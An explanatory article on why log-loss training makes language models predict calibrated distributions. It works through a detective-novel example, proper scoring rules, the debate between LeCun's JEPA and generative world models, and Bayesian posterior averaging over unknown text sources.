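# Next-token prediction under uncertainty: calibrated distributions and what they imply about world models

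## What is a next-token predictor, and what is the question about it?

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to everything that might come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are neural networks with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers first train these models to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a widely used textbook, gives the example "So long and thanks for". The next word may well be "all" or "the", but it is very unlikely to be "of" or "wasn't".

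Many texts can continue in several ways, and a predictor cannot always know which one will follow. One question is whether it should pick the most likely continuation or spread probability across several. A more disputed question is whether a program that spreads probability well must have learned something about the world behind the text as well as the text itself.

### Tokens, scores and probabilities

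Language models read and write in tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word, often with a space or punctuation mark attached. Most English tokens are whole words, but words in other languages tend to be split into smaller pieces. For example, Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in the twelve-word German title of one of Einstein's papers.

Given the tokens so far (the context), the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The scores, or logits, can be any real numbers. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The probabilities are therefore positive and add up to 1. In Jurafsky and Martin's example with a toy vocabulary of four words, "all" has a score of 1.2, "the" 0.9, "your" 0.1 and "that" −0.5. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33,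 0.15 and 0.08.

So the output is always a distribution, but that distribution can be arbitrarily lopsided. If one token scores 10 points higher than its only rival, it gets 99.995% of the probability. The form of the output layer therefore doesn't determine whether training should produce lopsided or spread-out distributions.

Here is a sentence to carry through what follows: "Maria waited at the bank for the". If the bank keeps money, "teller" or "manager" would fit. If it is the bank of a river, "ferry" would. Suppose a model gives "ferry" a probability of 0.1. Given "ferry", it gives "to" 0.4, and given "ferry to", it gives "arrive" 0.5. The probability of the whole continuation "ferry to arrive" is then 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.02. This is the chain rule of probability. For a context *c* and a string of tokens *x*₁ to *x*ₙ it reads

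P(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ | *c*) = P(*x*₁ | *c*) × P(*x*₂ | *c*, *x*₁) × … × P(*x*ₙ | *c*, *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ₋₁).

By the chain rule, a program that predicts only one token ahead also assigns a probability to every sentence, paragraph or book that could follow. The later factors in the product matter as much as the first. Once "ferry" appears, the river reading is nearly certain, and the probabilities of all later words should change accordingly.

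A chatbot user sees the chosen words but not the probabilities behind them. A separate procedure uses the model's distribution to choose each token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token each time, and Jurafsky and Martin report that the resulting text is generic and often repetitive. Random sampling draws each token with the probability the model gave it. Each odd token is improbable, but there are so many of them that one is occasionally drawn and spoils the sentence. A common compromise is to divide the scores by a number called the temperature before applying softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59, and at 0.1 it rises to 0.95. A reader who sees a model print "teller" can't tell from that word whether the model gave "ferry" a tenth of its probability or practically none.

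Training scores the probabilities that the model assigns. The right prediction at each position is the token that comes next in the text, so a chunk of five tokens yields four predictions to score. The score is the log loss, also called cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually occurred. In two examples from the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, a probability of 0.5 on the right token gives a loss of about 0.693, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.605. The training procedure averages the loss over all positions and repeatedly adjusts the network's numbers slightly to bring the average down. Logarithms turn products into sums, so by the chain rule the losses on the single tokens of a continuation add up to the loss on the whole continuation.

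This stage produces a base model, a language model trained only to predict text. The models that the public uses have also gone through post-training, which Jurafsky and Martin divide into three stages. Developers first train the model on instructions paired with good responses, still with log loss. Then they train it to produce responses that people prefer over ones that people reject, and finally they reward it for correct answers to problems in areas such as mathematics and logic. In the last two stages, the training objective is no longer the probability of the next token in an existing text. The theory in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) therefore predicts calibrated probabilities only for models trained with log loss, and leaves open how reinforcement learning affects them. Claims about "language models" in this area are often true only of base models or only of post-trained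 ones.

### Calibration, hidden states and world models

A predictor's probabilities are well-matched, or calibrated, if they agree with frequencies, so that about 70% of all the events to which it gives a probability of 70% happen. Calibration is a property of a large collection of predictions, so Maria turning out to be waiting for the ferry would not show that 0.1 was wrong. To test that, one would have to gather many places where the model gave some token a probability of 0.1 and see how often that token came next.

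In Maria's case, the words the model has so far don't show which kind of bank is meant, though the writer presumably knew. A fact like this, about the process producing the text but not directly shown in the text, is a hidden state. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes the general case. The world is in some state, which changes over time according to one set of probabilities. A second set governs what an observer sees in each state. The observer must infer the state from the observations alone.

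Hidden states can change from sentence to sentence. In the lecture *Language Models as World Models*, the MIT researcher Jacob Andreas (2024) describes texts that give instructions for pouring coloured liquids between beakers. Only the opening lines list what each beaker holds. But the instructions never call for emptying an empty beaker, so keeping track of the contents helps predict the next instruction.

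People who ask whether the network has a "world model" of the beakers can mean at least three different things by the term.

- In the weak sense, it has one if the hidden state can be read from the network's internal activity, for instance how much green liquid the second beaker holds at this point.
- The middle sense adds consistent rules for updating. When the text pours the second beaker into the first, the internal record changes as the beakers would, and two different series of instructions that leave the same contents lead to equivalent records.
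- In the strong sense, the same structure also gives right answers about interventions and new tasks: what the beakers would hold if someone had knocked one over halfway through, or how to get from these liquids to a particular mixture.

Andreas makes a roughly similar comparison using models of the solar system. A map shows which planet is nearest the sun. An orrery, a clockwork model with a crank, also shows when the planets will next line up. It takes a full simulation of gravity to show what would happen if Jupiter and Mars swapped places. He treats being a model as a matter of degree, which depends on what questions the thing can answer and how much work is left to the person asking.

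Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) give the most careful definition close to the weak sense in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* They divide a network's computation into two stages, from input to internal activity and from there to output. The activity contains a world model if some simple function of it, typically a linear one, reproduces a simple description of the world. They call the model learned only if no equally simple function of the raw input would have done as well, because otherwise the information was already easy to extract from the input. Their example is a network from 2017 that learned to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the reviewer liked the product, which is a clear example of a hidden state. Li and colleagues do not require that the network can work out the results of actions. They also do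 not take perfect predictions as proof of a model, since a long enough lookup table could predict every board position in tic-tac-toe.

The term "world model" has other meanings elsewhere, and Zhu calls it "surprisingly ambiguous". In reinforcement learning, where programs learn to act by trial and reward, a world model is usually a component that predicts what will happen after a given action. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) applies this idea to text with a "language world model" that generates what a computer terminal or a search engine would return after an agent's next command. Its output is itself the prediction of the world, so we can say that the network has a world model without looking inside it. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) separates models meant for understanding a present situation from models meant for rolling it forward. In the technology business, "world model"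 can even mean a rival to language models; ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) presents world models as the next frontier for computer scientists who find language models too limited. As *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) points out, a vision researcher may judge a world model by how good its pictures look and a reinforcement-learning researcher by whether it improves performance on a task, so strong results under one meaning may not be comparable with results under another.

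### From prediction to the world in four steps

With these terms the argument from prediction to world models can be put in four steps.

1. Text is ambiguous. In most places several continuations are possible, and the context does not decide between them.
2. Log loss rewards a distribution. A short proof shows that the lowest average loss goes to the predictor whose probabilities match the true ones, and a predictor that always stakes everything on its favourite does worse.
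3. The right distribution depends on beliefs about what produced the text. How much probability "ferry" deserves depends on how likely it is that Maria's bank is a river bank, and on what people wait for at rivers.
4. So a good predictor models the world. To get the probabilities right across all kinds of text, it must represent the hidden states behind them and how they change.

Evidence for the first step goes back to the late 1940s and early 1950s, when Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people guess a text letter by letter and told them the right letter whenever they missed. In the sample that Jurafsky and Martin reprint, the player misses most often at the beginnings of words and wherever many words could follow. Some contexts, such as "The square root of 4 is", leave little doubt about what comes next. The fourth step is the disputed one, and its meaning depends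 on the sense of "world model", so someone could accept it in the weak sense and deny it in the strong one.

Its best-known advocate is Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and in 2023 its chief scientist. In March of that year, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4, he discussed this view on stage with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker NVIDIA. Sutskever said that a network trained to predict the next word learns "some representation of the process that produced the text" in order to compress statistical correlations really well, even though it may look as if it learns only the correlations. NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023) reports the phrase, and *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023) is a full transcript. On this view, text is a projection of the world, and the better a network predicts text, the more of the world it recovers, including people's hopes and motives. For example,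 he said, networks trained on text alone place red nearer to orange than to blue, because even visual facts gradually get into what people write.

In a conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel the same year, he made the stronger claim that predicting the next token well means understanding "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". He granted that this is statistics, then asked what about the world creates those statistics. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and analogy, interprets him as claiming that language models have the kind of robust world models that people use to reason about cause and effect. She contrasts his view with that of other prominent researchers, who attribute language models' success to approximate retrieval from a vast store of memorized text.

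Sutskever gave Huang the example of a detective novel with a complicated plot and many characters and clues. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone in a room and says he will reveal who committed the crime. The text stops just before the name, and the predictor has to predict the next word. Knowledge of grammar and detective-story phrasing is enough to expect a name, but getting the right one requires having followed the plot.

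A clever enough reader could work out who did it from the clues in this novel, but suppose a reader reaches the last page undecided and thinks it 60% likely that the butler did it, 30% the niece and 10% the doctor. Under log loss, that reader should predict each name with those same probabilities. (Strictly, the reader must divide the butler's 60% further, since the detective might use his first name, his surname or "Mr".) Putting 98% on the butler and 1% on each of the others would lower the loss from 0.51 to 0.02 if the butler did it, but raise it from 1.2 to 4.6 if the niece did.

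A second reader has worked out the clues and gives the niece a probability of 99%. When the detective names her, this reader's loss is 0.01 and the undecided reader's is 1.2, though the undecided reader made the best of what they knew. On Sutskever's account, the two readers differ in understanding. A month after the talk with Huang, he told an audience at Stanford that understanding is hard to define but prediction error is easy to measure and reduce, so developers train models to reduce it. In the same answer, recorded in Stanford eCorner's *Inside OpenAI* (2023), he came closest to describing the undecided reader when he said that a network with an excellent sense of what comes next "can't see the future, but it can narrow down the possibilities".

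## Why does the training loss reward a distribution over a single guess?

Suppose the undecided reader of the detective novel is right that, among all the novels that reach the last page in this state, the butler did it in 60%, the niece in 30% and the doctor in 10%. Then a forecast of 60/30/10 has a lower average log loss than any other forecast. A short proof shows that the true distribution has the lowest average log loss for any context and any vocabulary.

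### Expected log loss is entropy plus KL divergence

Let *p*(*x*) be the true probability of token *x* in some context, meaning how often *x* follows that context in the kind of text the model learns from. Let *q*(*x*) be the probability the model gives it. When *x* occurs, the loss is −log *q*(*x*), and *x* occurs with probability *p*(*x*). The expected loss, with the sum running over all tokens, is therefore

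L(*q*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log *q*(*x*).

Adding and subtracting the same quantity splits it into two parts:

L(*q*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log *p*(*x*) + Σ *p*(*x*) log [*p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)].

The first term is the entropy of the true distribution. It does not contain *q*, so training cannot lower it. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the extra loss from predicting with *q* when *p* is true.

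KL divergence is never negative. To see why, take natural logarithms and use the fact that ln *t* is at most *t* − 1, with equality only at *t* = 1. Put *t* = *q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*) and sum over the tokens that can occur:

−KL = Σ *p*(*x*) ln [*q*(*x*) / *p*(*x*)] ≤ Σ *p*(*x*) [*q*(*x*) / *p*(*x*) − 1] = Σ *q*(*x*) − Σ *p*(*x*) ≤ 0.

The last step holds because the true probabilities of those tokens add up to 1 and the model's add up to at most 1. Equality requires *q*(*x*) = *p*(*x*) for every token. So the expected loss is lowest only when the model predicts the true distribution.

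For the novel, we use base-2 logarithms, which give the loss in bits (one bit is 0.693 on the natural-logarithm scale). The truthful forecast has an average loss of 0.6 × 0.737 + 0.3 × 1.737 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 1.295 bits, all of which is entropy. A forecast that gives each suspect a third has a loss of 1.585 bits whoever did it, of which 0.290 is KL divergence. The 98/1/1 forecast has a loss of only 0.03 bits when the butler did it but 6.64 bits otherwise, and averages about 2.68. Treating the suspects as equally likely therefore gives a much lower average loss than being overconfident in the likeliest one.

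A reader who assigns probability 1 to the butler has an infinite expected loss, because the butler is innocent in 40% of the novels and −log 0 is infinite. Softmax never outputs an exact zero, so a real network's loss is finite, but it can still be large. If the network's logit for the butler is 10 higher than for each of the others, its average loss is about 5.8 bits.

*A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (Saunshi, Malladi and Arora, 2020) states the result for every context that occurs in the text. The loss doesn't constrain the model on contexts that never occur. The paper also proves a weaker version for networks of the usual design, which represent the context as a vector much shorter than the vocabulary and compare it with a vector for each token. These networks can't represent every possible distribution. If the token vectors are held fixed,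 the best such network is only guaranteed to get the probability-weighted average of the token vectors right, meaning that its own probabilities give the same average as the true ones. If "ferry" and "boat" have nearly the same vector, the network may get their combined probability right and the split between them wrong.

### How single continuations teach a distribution

Each training text shows only one continuation of a context, such as a novel's single ending, and most long contexts occur only once. It may seem odd that a network could learn to give three possible continuations probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% when every example effectively puts 100% on one of them.

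Training moves each token's score a small step against the slope of the log loss. That slope is *q*(*x*) − 1 for the token that occurred and *q*(*x*) for every other token. Suppose a network gives the butler, the niece and the doctor probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1%. If the next novel ends with the butler, his score rises by only 0.02 of a step and the other two fall by 0.01 each. If the niece did it, the butler's score falls by 0.98 of a step and hers rises by 0.99. Over many novels in the true proportions of 60/30/10, the butler's score falls by an average of 0.98 − 0.60 = 0.38 per novel, while the niece's rises by 0.29 and the doctor's by 0.09. These average changes are all zero only when the model's probabilities equal the true frequencies. The mix of examples supplies those frequencies, so they don't have to be given to the network separately.

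The training loss rewards a distribution only if many examples adjust the same parameters. A lookup table with a separate row for every context would see one ending per row and learn to put 100% on it. A neural network uses the same parameters for all contexts, so it makes similar predictions for contexts it represents similarly. Suppose it represents ten novels identically at the last page, and six end with the butler, three with the niece and one with the doctor. It gets the lowest total loss across the ten by giving those endings probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%.

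A big enough network that reads the same text many times can still memorize individual endings. Its loss on the training text then falls below the entropy. This is impossible on fresh text, where being certain of a memorized ending leads to a very high loss when a different one follows. Developers therefore also measure the loss on text they kept out of training.

### Other losses reward other answers

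The truthful forecast wins because of the way log loss does the scoring. A loss is a proper scoring rule if its expected value is lowest when the forecaster reports the true distribution. It is strictly proper if no other report does as well. There are infinitely many strictly proper rules. The best known after log loss is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. Count the outcome that occurred as 1 and all the others as 0, and add up the squared gaps between these numbers and the forecast. The expected score is

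Σ *p*(*x*)[1 − *p*(*x*)] + Σ [*q*(*x*) − *p*(*x*)]²,

which again consists of a floor that the forecaster can't change and a penalty that vanishes only at the truth. But the Brier score is gentler on overconfidence. No single miss can cost more than 2.

Log loss has two practical advantages for text. First, when there are more than two possible outcomes, it is the only strictly proper scoring rule, apart from rescaled versions, that depends on just the probability the model gave to the outcome that occurred. Second, by the chain rule, the losses on individual tokens add up to the loss on the whole sequence, which is not true of Brier scores. By the same rule, a model with the right distribution at each token has the right distribution over whole continuations.

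Scoring by accuracy rewards a single guess. Suppose the butler is guilty in 60% of novels, the niece in 30% and the doctor in 10%, and the reader scores a point for naming the culprit. Always naming the butler is right 60% of the time, while drawing a name from the true distribution is right only 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 46% of the time. The reader therefore gains nothing from knowing that the niece is three times as likely as the doctor. If the reader instead reports a distribution and someone draws the name from it, the best report puts 100% on the butler.

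| Forecast: butler / niece / doctor | Log loss in bits (lower is better) | Brier score (lower is better) | Chance that a name drawn from it is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 / 30 / 10 | 1.295 | 0.540 | 46% |
| a third each | 1.585 | 0.667 | 33% |
| 98 / 1 / 1 | 2.68 | 0.777 | 59% |
| 100 / 0 / 0 | infinite | 0.800 | 60% |

A fully certain prediction ranks last under both proper scoring rules but first under accuracy. In post-training, developers use rewards for correct answers, which are similar to accuracy in this way.

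When the outcome is a number, the most common loss is squared error. Suppose Maria's ferry comes at nine on half the days and at eleven on the other half. The expected squared error of a guess is the variance of the arrival times plus the squared distance between the guess and their mean. The best guess is therefore ten o'clock, even though the ferry never comes at ten. Guessing ten gives an average squared error of 1, compared with 2 for guessing nine.

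The Brier score is also a squared error, and the mean always minimizes expected squared error. For tokens, the target is a list of ones and zeros, and the average of such lists over many novels is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), which is the distribution itself. For times of day, the average of nine and eleven is ten, which is a single time rather than a distribution. The mean can therefore be useless for predicting times, positions or pictures.

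### Predicting the next state by squared error

Many models turn each moment of a video or other signal into a vector of numbers, called a latent, and learn to predict the next latent by minimizing squared error. In *One-Step Next-Latent Prediction Is Not a World Model* (September 2026), Wang, Cai and Hong worked out what this training can learn. They define a world model as a distribution over the next state that one can roll forward by drawing a state, feeding it back in and drawing again.

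Write *z* for the current latent, *z*′ for the next one and *m*(*z*) for the average next latent given the current one. For any guessing function *f*, they show that

E‖*f*(*z*) − *z*′‖² = E‖*m*(*z*) − *z*′‖² + E‖*f*(*z*) − *m*(*z*)‖²,

where E means the average over the data. This has the same form as entropy plus KL divergence, but here the penalty vanishes when the model has found a mean. The floor reveals the total size of the scatter around that mean and nothing about its shape. A process whose next states form one cloud and a process whose next states form two separate clouds can have the same mean and the same floor, and the loss can't tell them apart.

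Their counterexample shows that even the mean can be wrong after the first step. Each state is the square of the previous one plus random noise with mean 0 and variance 1, so the perfect one-step guess is the square of the current state. Starting from 0, the guess for the next state is 0, and feeding that back in gives 0 again. But the actual next state is just the noise, whose square averages 1, so the true mean two steps ahead is 1. The training loss doesn't measure this error because it scores only one-step guesses, and those are correct.

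In their other main example, which is linear, each value is 0.9 times the previous one plus noise of variance 1. The trained model learns a coefficient of 0.9001 and has a one-step error of 0.998. When it runs on its own predictions, the error grows to 1.81 after two steps, 3.01 after four, 4.30 after eight and 5.10 after sixteen. In training, the model always starts from the true current value, so its measured error would stay at 0.998 however long the sequence.

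The error grows because the future is that uncertain, not because the model fits poorly. A forecaster who knows the true coefficient also gets 5.10 at sixteen steps, and training on eight-step forecasts doesn't help. But the point forecast doesn't show how far off it may be. This is easy to fix here because the process is linear and the noise follows a bell curve. If we measure the leftover scatter and add fresh noise of that size at every step, the model produces the right distribution at every horizon. Wang and colleagues say this too, which makes their title rather stronger than their result for linear processes. When the process isn't linear or the noise doesn't follow a bell curve, the shape of the scatter matters as well as its size.

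Sometimes the input lacks information the model needs. In another of their experiments, a point travels around a circle and the model receives only one of its two coordinates. A single reading can match two positions on the circle with different futures. A network that receives only the current reading has an eight-step error of 2.27, while one that receives the last eight readings has an error of 0.03, with the same one-step loss. These experiments all use small artificial processes, which are suitable for checking the algebra but don't show how much such errors matter in large video models.

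### LeCun's case for predicting representations

Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, is the best-known opponent of predicting distributions over raw data, but he accepts the mathematics for text. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, he says that a model cannot know exactly which word comes next but can easily give a distribution over words, because the number of words is finite. He calls a distribution over all possible video frames "mathematically intractable". Even a grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades has about 10 to the power of 24,000 possible versions, too many for a softmax to compute a score for each.

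He also objects that most of the detail isn't worth predicting. According to 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, a Chinese report of his keynote at the ECCV computer-vision conference in September 2026, he called pixel prediction a false problem. If a camera points at the corner of a room, the next frame depends on whether somebody walks in or the light changes, and the current frame doesn't show whether either will happen. He proposes predicting an abstract description of the scene instead. In the conversation with Manyika, he compares this to using the gas law to predict the pressure of a gas without tracking the position of every molecule.

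The joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which LeCun proposed in 2022, puts this into practice. An encoder network turns both the visible part of the input and the missing or future part into vectors. A predictor network then estimates the missing part's vector from the visible part's vector, so the system doesn't have to reproduce pixels.

LeCun wants to use such models for planning. Brown University (2026) quotes his definition of a world model as a system that takes the current state and an imagined action and predicts the resulting state, which is close to the strong sense of the term. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that his company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion for this work in March 2026. In *World Models* (LeCun, 2026), his slides for an April lecture at Brown, he advised colleagues to "abandon generative models" and to abandon probabilistic ones.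 At ECCV he repeated the advice about generative models and told researchers to stop working on language models.

The argument from intractability is weaker than it seems, because a model can represent a distribution without listing every outcome. Nobody can list all thousand-word texts, but language models handle them by using the chain rule to predict one token at a time. In principle, the same method works for pieces of a picture. LeCun replies that people have tried cutting video into tokens and that it doesn't work very well. But diffusion offers another way to get a distribution. Video generators based on it start from random noise and remove it in steps until a video remains. Each step uses a guess trained with squared error, and the random starting point makes the videos vary. Such a model can produce samples without computing a probability for each video.

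LeCun's slides cite *Deep multi-scale video prediction beyond mean square error*, a 2016 paper he wrote with Michael Mathieu and Camille Couprie, to show that predicted pixels come out blurry. When a ball may go left or right, training with squared error should produce a blurry frame, because it favors the average of the two pictures. So the blur is evidence against predicting a single guess more than against predicting a distribution.

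His point about wasted effort is stronger, and some evidence supports it. Unpredictable detail adds to the entropy without changing which predictor is best, but a real network has limited capacity and has to use some of it on details like the flicker of leaves. The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that a robot-planning version of V-JEPA 2, a JEPA for video, needs about 16 seconds to choose an action, compared with about 4 minutes for planning by generating pixels. It also describes a probing study in which prediction, not reconstruction, made a video model's latents informative about actions. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026) reports that researchers have found signs of intuitive physics in JEPA models, while it remains unclear whether video generators reliably capture physical laws.

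It is hard to know which details a model can safely ignore. In text, the target is fixed, so the next token is "niece" whatever the network does. A JEPA's encoder helps determine the target, so training can lower the loss either by improving the predictions or by leaving detail out of the target. In the extreme case, called collapse, the encoder gives every input the same vector, which makes the predictions perfect but useless. JEPAs include an extra mechanism to prevent collapse, but the encoder may still drop details that matter. In the detective novel, the undecided reader can't predict the murderer's name, and an encoder that dropped the name could predict only that the detective will name somebody.

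If the encoder keeps such a detail, the next latent is uncertain too, and the choice of loss matters as much as before. *JEPA-x* (2026) describes the loss of LeWorldModel, a JEPA that LeCun presents in his slides, as the squared error of the next latent plus a penalty that keeps the latents evenly spread in all directions. The squared error trains the model to predict the mean of the possible next latents. The penalty prevents collapse but can't make the model predict a distribution. Wang and colleagues prove that, with the encoder held fixed, a simplified version of the penalty has no effect on the learned step from one state to the next. When they raised the penalty's weight a hundredfold, the eight-step error stayed between 0.78 and 0.85. According to *MJEPA* (2026), models in the style of V-JEPA use absolute error instead, which trains them to predict a median, still a single point.

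*MDN-VJEPA* (Huang, 2026) compared planning with a full distribution to planning with only its average. In the simulation, a robot has to get past an obstacle, and a hidden random event sends it along one of two routes. Huang trained a network to predict several possible paths, each with a probability and its own spread, and used it with two planners. The planner that used only the average path collided 55.6% of the time, while the one that used the whole distribution collided 0.25% of the time. The average path may look safe even when one of the possible paths runs into the obstacle.

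A third planner used a different network that predicted the future as one broad bell curve. The planner almost never collided, but its routes were about 25% longer because the curve put probability in the gap between the two real paths, so it took a very cautious detour. In a simpler test, Huang moved the two branches so close together that they overlapped, and the single bell curve was as accurate as the more elaborate forecast. The size of the effect therefore depends on how well separated the possible futures are. Huang also gave the networks the robot's state directly, so the simulation can't show whether an encoder trained on real video would have kept the information about the two routes.

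LeCun would replace probabilistic models with energy-based models, which can still represent more than one possible outcome. They give each outcome a number, called its energy, that is low if the outcome fits the past and high if it doesn't. Such a model can assign low energy to both routes and high energy to outcomes in between. It also saves computation by avoiding the sum over all outcomes needed to turn energies into probabilities. But a JEPA that measures squared distance from one predicted point has only one energy minimum, unless it gets an additional variable that selects among futures. Even when both routes have low energy, a planner needs to know how often each occurs to decide whether a detour is worthwhile, and the definition of an energy doesn't tie it to a frequency.

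A theorem from LeCun's circle has a similar limit. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) proves that a JEPA with the even-spread penalty recovers the variables behind its observations, up to a rotation, if and only if those variables follow bell curves. This is a strong guarantee about the weak sense of "world model", because a linear map can then read off the hidden state. But the guarantee doesn't cover a choice between two routes or three suspects, because such a choice doesn't follow a bell curve.

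Few studies have directly compared the two approaches so far. In *Video Generation Models are General-Purpose Vision Learners*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) adapted a video generator and V-JEPA to estimate how far away things are, using the same 7,500 artificial videos for both. The average relative error was 0.281 for V-JEPA and 0.122 for the smaller of two generators. That generator was about twice V-JEPA's size and had learned from different data, so the gap may not be due to the training objective alone, and the comparison tested distance estimation rather than planning. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that generative prediction doesn't work for video. The generator works on compressed latents rather than pixels, so a model can predict in a representation and still produce a distribution.

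JEPAs are improving fast at planning. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) reports that success rates rose from 28.6% to 89.7% on tasks that involve touching and pushing objects, and from 10.9% to 46.2% on tasks with many steps. These gains are over earlier JEPAs, so they don't show whether JEPAs plan better than generative models. LeWAM also uses flow matching, a generative method related to diffusion, to learn a distribution over actions. It draws candidate actions from that distribution and chooses among them using its predictions of the next latent state.

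## What should a predictor do when it cannot see what produced the text?

When a predictor can't tell which of several sources is writing, its best prediction is an average of what each source would write next, weighted by how probable each source is given the text so far. The undecided reader gave the butler 60% because the butler was guilty in 60% of such novels, but readers can't look that number up. They do have ideas about what kind of writer is at work, and a writer who likes obvious villains would end the book differently from one who likes surprises.

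In the earlier example of Maria at the bank, suppose 20% of the texts containing "Maria waited at the bank for the" are about river banks and the rest are about money. If half of the river texts continue with "ferry" and none of the money texts do, "ferry" should get a probability of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Its probability would be 0.5 if the predictor knew the text was about a river bank, and 0 if it knew the text was about money. A predictor that first settled on the more likely meaning of "bank" would give "ferry" a probability of 0, and would have an infinite loss in the 10% of cases where "ferry" came next.

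### The posterior average

Suppose each text comes about in two steps. Chance first picks a source *h* with probability *w*(*h*), called the prior. The source then writes the text *x* with probability Pₕ(*x*). Over all sources, the probability of the text is

M(*x*) = Σ *w*(*h*) Pₕ(*x*).

M is a mixture of the sources. The true probability that token *a* follows *x* is M(*xa*) / M(*x*), and no other prediction has a lower expected log loss. Each source writes *xa* with probability Pₕ(*x*) × Pₕ(*a* | *x*), so

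M(*a* | *x*) = Σ *w*(*h* | *x*) Pₕ(*a* | *x*), where *w*(*h* | *x*) = *w*(*h*) Pₕ(*x*) / M(*x*).

The new weight *w*(*h* | *x*) is the posterior probability of source *h*, which is its prior adjusted by Bayes' rule for how well it explains the text *x*. A predictor that averages the sources' predictions using these weights is Bayes-optimal.

Li and Teng (2026) explain in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* that a flexible enough model with the lowest possible average log loss on a mix of sources makes the same predictions as the posterior average, without being given the prior or taught Bayes' rule. Its prior is each source's share of the training text, which may differ from how often things happen in the world. Examples in the context shift the posterior, which helps explain why a language model can pick up a new task from a few of them while its parameters stay fixed. A network might store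 that posterior internally as a belief state or reach the same predictions in some other way.

### A source that alternates or tosses a coin

Suppose a text of zeros and ones comes from one of two equally common kinds of source. An alternating source picks its first symbol at random and then alternates. A coin source tosses a fair coin for every symbol. The text so far is 0101.

An alternating source writes 0101 with probability 1/2, because only the first symbol is random. A coin writes it with probability 1/16. The posterior probability of alternation is therefore (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/16) = 8/9. An alternating source would certainly write 0 next, and a coin would do so half the time, so

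P(0 | 0101) = 8/9 × 1 + 1/9 × 1/2 = 17/18, or about 94%.

| Text so far | Probability that the source alternates | Probability that the next symbol differs from the last |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 01 | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| 010 | 4/5 | 9/10 |
| 0101 | 8/9 | 17/18 |
| 01010 | 16/17 | 33/34 |
| 01011 | 0 | 1/2 |

Suppose the source is in fact a coin. The true chance of a 0 is then 1/2, but the predictor gives it 94%. This is still the best prediction possible from the text alone, because eight in nine texts that begin with 0101 come from alternating sources, and 0 comes next in 17 out of 18. A predictor that gave 1/2 would lose 1 bit on each of these texts, while one that gave the posterior average, 17/18, would lose 0.31 bits on average.

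Corielli (2026), in *The Need for an External Observer*, uses an example like this to define what he calls a sufficiency gap. A text is sufficient if knowing the source as well would not change the prediction of the next symbol. The gap is the entropy of the next symbol given the true source, minus the entropy of the prediction from the text alone. When the source is a coin and the text has alternated so far, the gap is

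1 − H((1 + π)/2),

where π is the posterior probability of alternation and H(*p*) is the entropy, in bits, of a choice between two outcomes with probabilities *p* and 1 − *p*. After 0101 it is 1 − 0.31 = 0.69 bits. A bigger network or more training can't reduce it, because the predictor is already using the text perfectly.

Corielli calls the result "false authority", which fits when the source is a coin but is one-sided as a description of the predictor. In the other eight-ninths of cases the source alternates, so the next symbol is certain and the predictor is less sure than it could be. Learning the source would make the predictor more certain by about 0.20 bits, averaged over all texts that begin with 0101. The gap also doesn't measure how much the error adds to the loss. If the source is a coin, the expected loss on the next symbol is 2.13 bits, compared with 1 bit for a predictor that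 knows the source is a coin.

Raising the temperature doesn't solve the problem. At a temperature of 2, the predicted probability of 0 falls from 94% to 80%, which is closer to the truth for a coin, but if the source alternates, the chance of drawing the wrong symbol rises from 5.6% to 19.5%. Outside evidence helps if it is reliable enough. Suppose a database identifies the type of source correctly with probability γ, and it returns "coin". Corielli shows that the coin then becomes the more likely hypothesis only if γ is greater than the posterior probability of alternation, here 8/9. An accuracy of 90% is barely above this threshold, and the predictor still gives 0 a probability of 74%.

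More text also helps the predictor identify the source, if the source never changes. A coin has less than one chance in a thousand of alternating through another ten symbols. In Corielli's own version, the source can switch between the two kinds from one symbol to the next, so the predictor can never be permanently sure which kind it is reading.

### How much not knowing the source can cost

When a coin source finally breaks the pattern with 01011, the predictor loses log₂ 18 = 4.17 bits on a single symbol. Over the whole text, however, there is a limit to what it can lose by not knowing the source. M(*x*) is a sum in which no term is negative, so it is at least as large as any one of its terms:

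M(*x*) ≥ *w*(*h*) Pₕ(*x*).

Taking negative logarithms gives

−log M(*x*) ≤ −log Pₕ(*x*) + log [1/*w*(*h*)].

By the chain rule, the left side is the mixture's total log loss on the text, so this loss exceeds that of any hypothesis in the mixture by at most the logarithm of one over that hypothesis's prior weight. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives this proof, which needs no assumption about how the text was produced.

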